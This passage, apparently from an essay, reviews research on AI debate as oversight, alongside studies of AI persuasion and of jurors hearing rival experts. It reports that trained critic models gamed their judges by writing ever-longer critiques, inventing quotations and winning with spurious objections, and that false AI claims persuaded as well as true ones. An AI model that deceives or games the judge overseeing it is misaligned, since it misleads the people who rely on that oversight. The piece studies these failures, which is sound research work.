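Bob caused the opposite problem. In early trials with no limit on the length of his critiques, he learned to write more and more, and soon won on almost every problem, including those Alice had solved correctly, because length impressed the judge. Limiting critiques to 150 words stopped this, but also kept Bob from fully explaining subtle mistakes. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably teach debaters to fool the judge unless designers restrict them in some way.

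When the judge was deliberately weakened, Bob bluffed even within the word limit, inventing quotations from Alice's solution and writing in capital letters. The judge could have checked the quotations against the solution in front of it, but it often believed him, so the exoteric evidence didn't help when the judge failed to look at it. A further round did help in this case, because letting Alice reply made the judge more accurate.

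Kenton and colleagues also rewarded Bob for leading the judge to the correct verdict, whichever it was. He learned to do this only slowly, although a separate test showed that he could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones. Convincing a weaker judge of the truth was therefore quite a different skill from recognizing it.

Other training experiments had mixed results. Kenton and colleagues describe similar work by Wells and colleagues in which the solutions improved, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, by the research group Arcadia Alignment, imitated training by having models produce several arguments and keep the one most likely to win. Kenton and colleagues report that adding a critic made the solutions more accurate, but making the critic better at winning added little. Arcadia Alignment worries that on hard-to-check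 questions, models will become convincing faster than they become accurate.

### Persuasion without an opponent

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared how well leading AI systems and expert humans change people's opinions. The 56 debaters in the first study had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the policy issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. People in the United Kingdom rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with either an AI system or a human, and then rated their agreement again. The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

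Nobody argued for the other side in these conversations, so the setup was closer to an adviser who has to defend an assigned answer than to a debate game. The questions were about policy and had no answer key, so the study can't show whether judges reached the truth. Still, it shows how hard an opponent's job might be.

The AI systems' advantage came mainly from volume. They wrote 294 words per message with almost no delay, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited an AI system to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had since received coaching. The limit also cut the system's factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

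False claims were about as persuasive as true ones. People's sense that their partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with how many of the claims were inaccurate. A novice who is impressed by how much an expert has to say is therefore relying on something a quack can easily provide. An opponent could help by pointing out the false claims, but she would need time to refute each one. Short statements, which Irving and colleagues proposed for other reasons, would make refuting them easier. Kenton and colleagues' word limit worked in much the same way against Bob.

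### Jurors who hear two experts

Courts often assume that a rival expert will help jurors recognize bad science. Levett and Kovera (2008) tested this in *The Effectiveness of Opposing Expert Witnesses for Educating Jurors about Unreliable Expert Evidence*. Mock jurors read a criminal trial transcript in which an expert testified for the defense. The researchers varied how sound the defense expert's research was, whether the prosecution called its own expert, and whether the prosecution's expert criticized the methods behind that research.

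The rival expert made jurors more skeptical of expert testimony in general, rather than helping them tell flawed research from sound research. Jurors were also more likely to convict if they heard a prosecution expert, whether or not that expert addressed the research methods.

A rival expert can make jurors more skeptical without helping them tell sound studies from flawed ones. Suppose jurors would believe a sound study 70% of the time and a flawed one 60% of the time. If a rival expert lowers both figures by 20 points, jurors believe both kinds of study less often, but the gap between them is still 10 points.

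This experiment is the closest to Goldman's case, and its result is discouraging for him. It is only one study, and its jurors read a transcript instead of watching witnesses. But the jurors resemble the AI judges who summarized a critic's objection without checking it. They noticed that the two experts disagreed but apparently didn't learn which had the better reasons. The people who judged debates about stories could check quotations against each other, but a juror has much less to check in a criticism of research methods, unless someone breaks it down into something he can see for himself.

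### Harder cases

In the story experiments, the judge is weaker only because he hasn't read the story. He could read it in an hour, and once he sees the relevant lines he understands them as well as the debaters do. Nobody could catch up that way with a debater who understood a science that no human did. Kenton and colleagues used a less capable model as the judge, but it came from the same family as the debaters and could solve most of the problems. The people who judged Claude Opus 4.5 faced a larger gap, but on questions that researchers had already settled.

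The experiments also provide little evidence about arguments built to hide their flaws. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* notes that its short exchanges lack the structure in which obfuscated arguments arise. Kenton and colleagues instructed their debaters to mislead, but left for future work the study of debaters that had learned to deceive during earlier training. They expect judges to have more trouble on subjective questions, where it is harder than in mathematics to tell a plausible argument from a sound one.

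Most of the experiments match a debater with a copy of itself or with someone of similar skill, but Goldman worries that the better debater may be wrong. To test this directly, researchers would have to give the false answer to a much stronger debater and see how often the judge still chose the truth.
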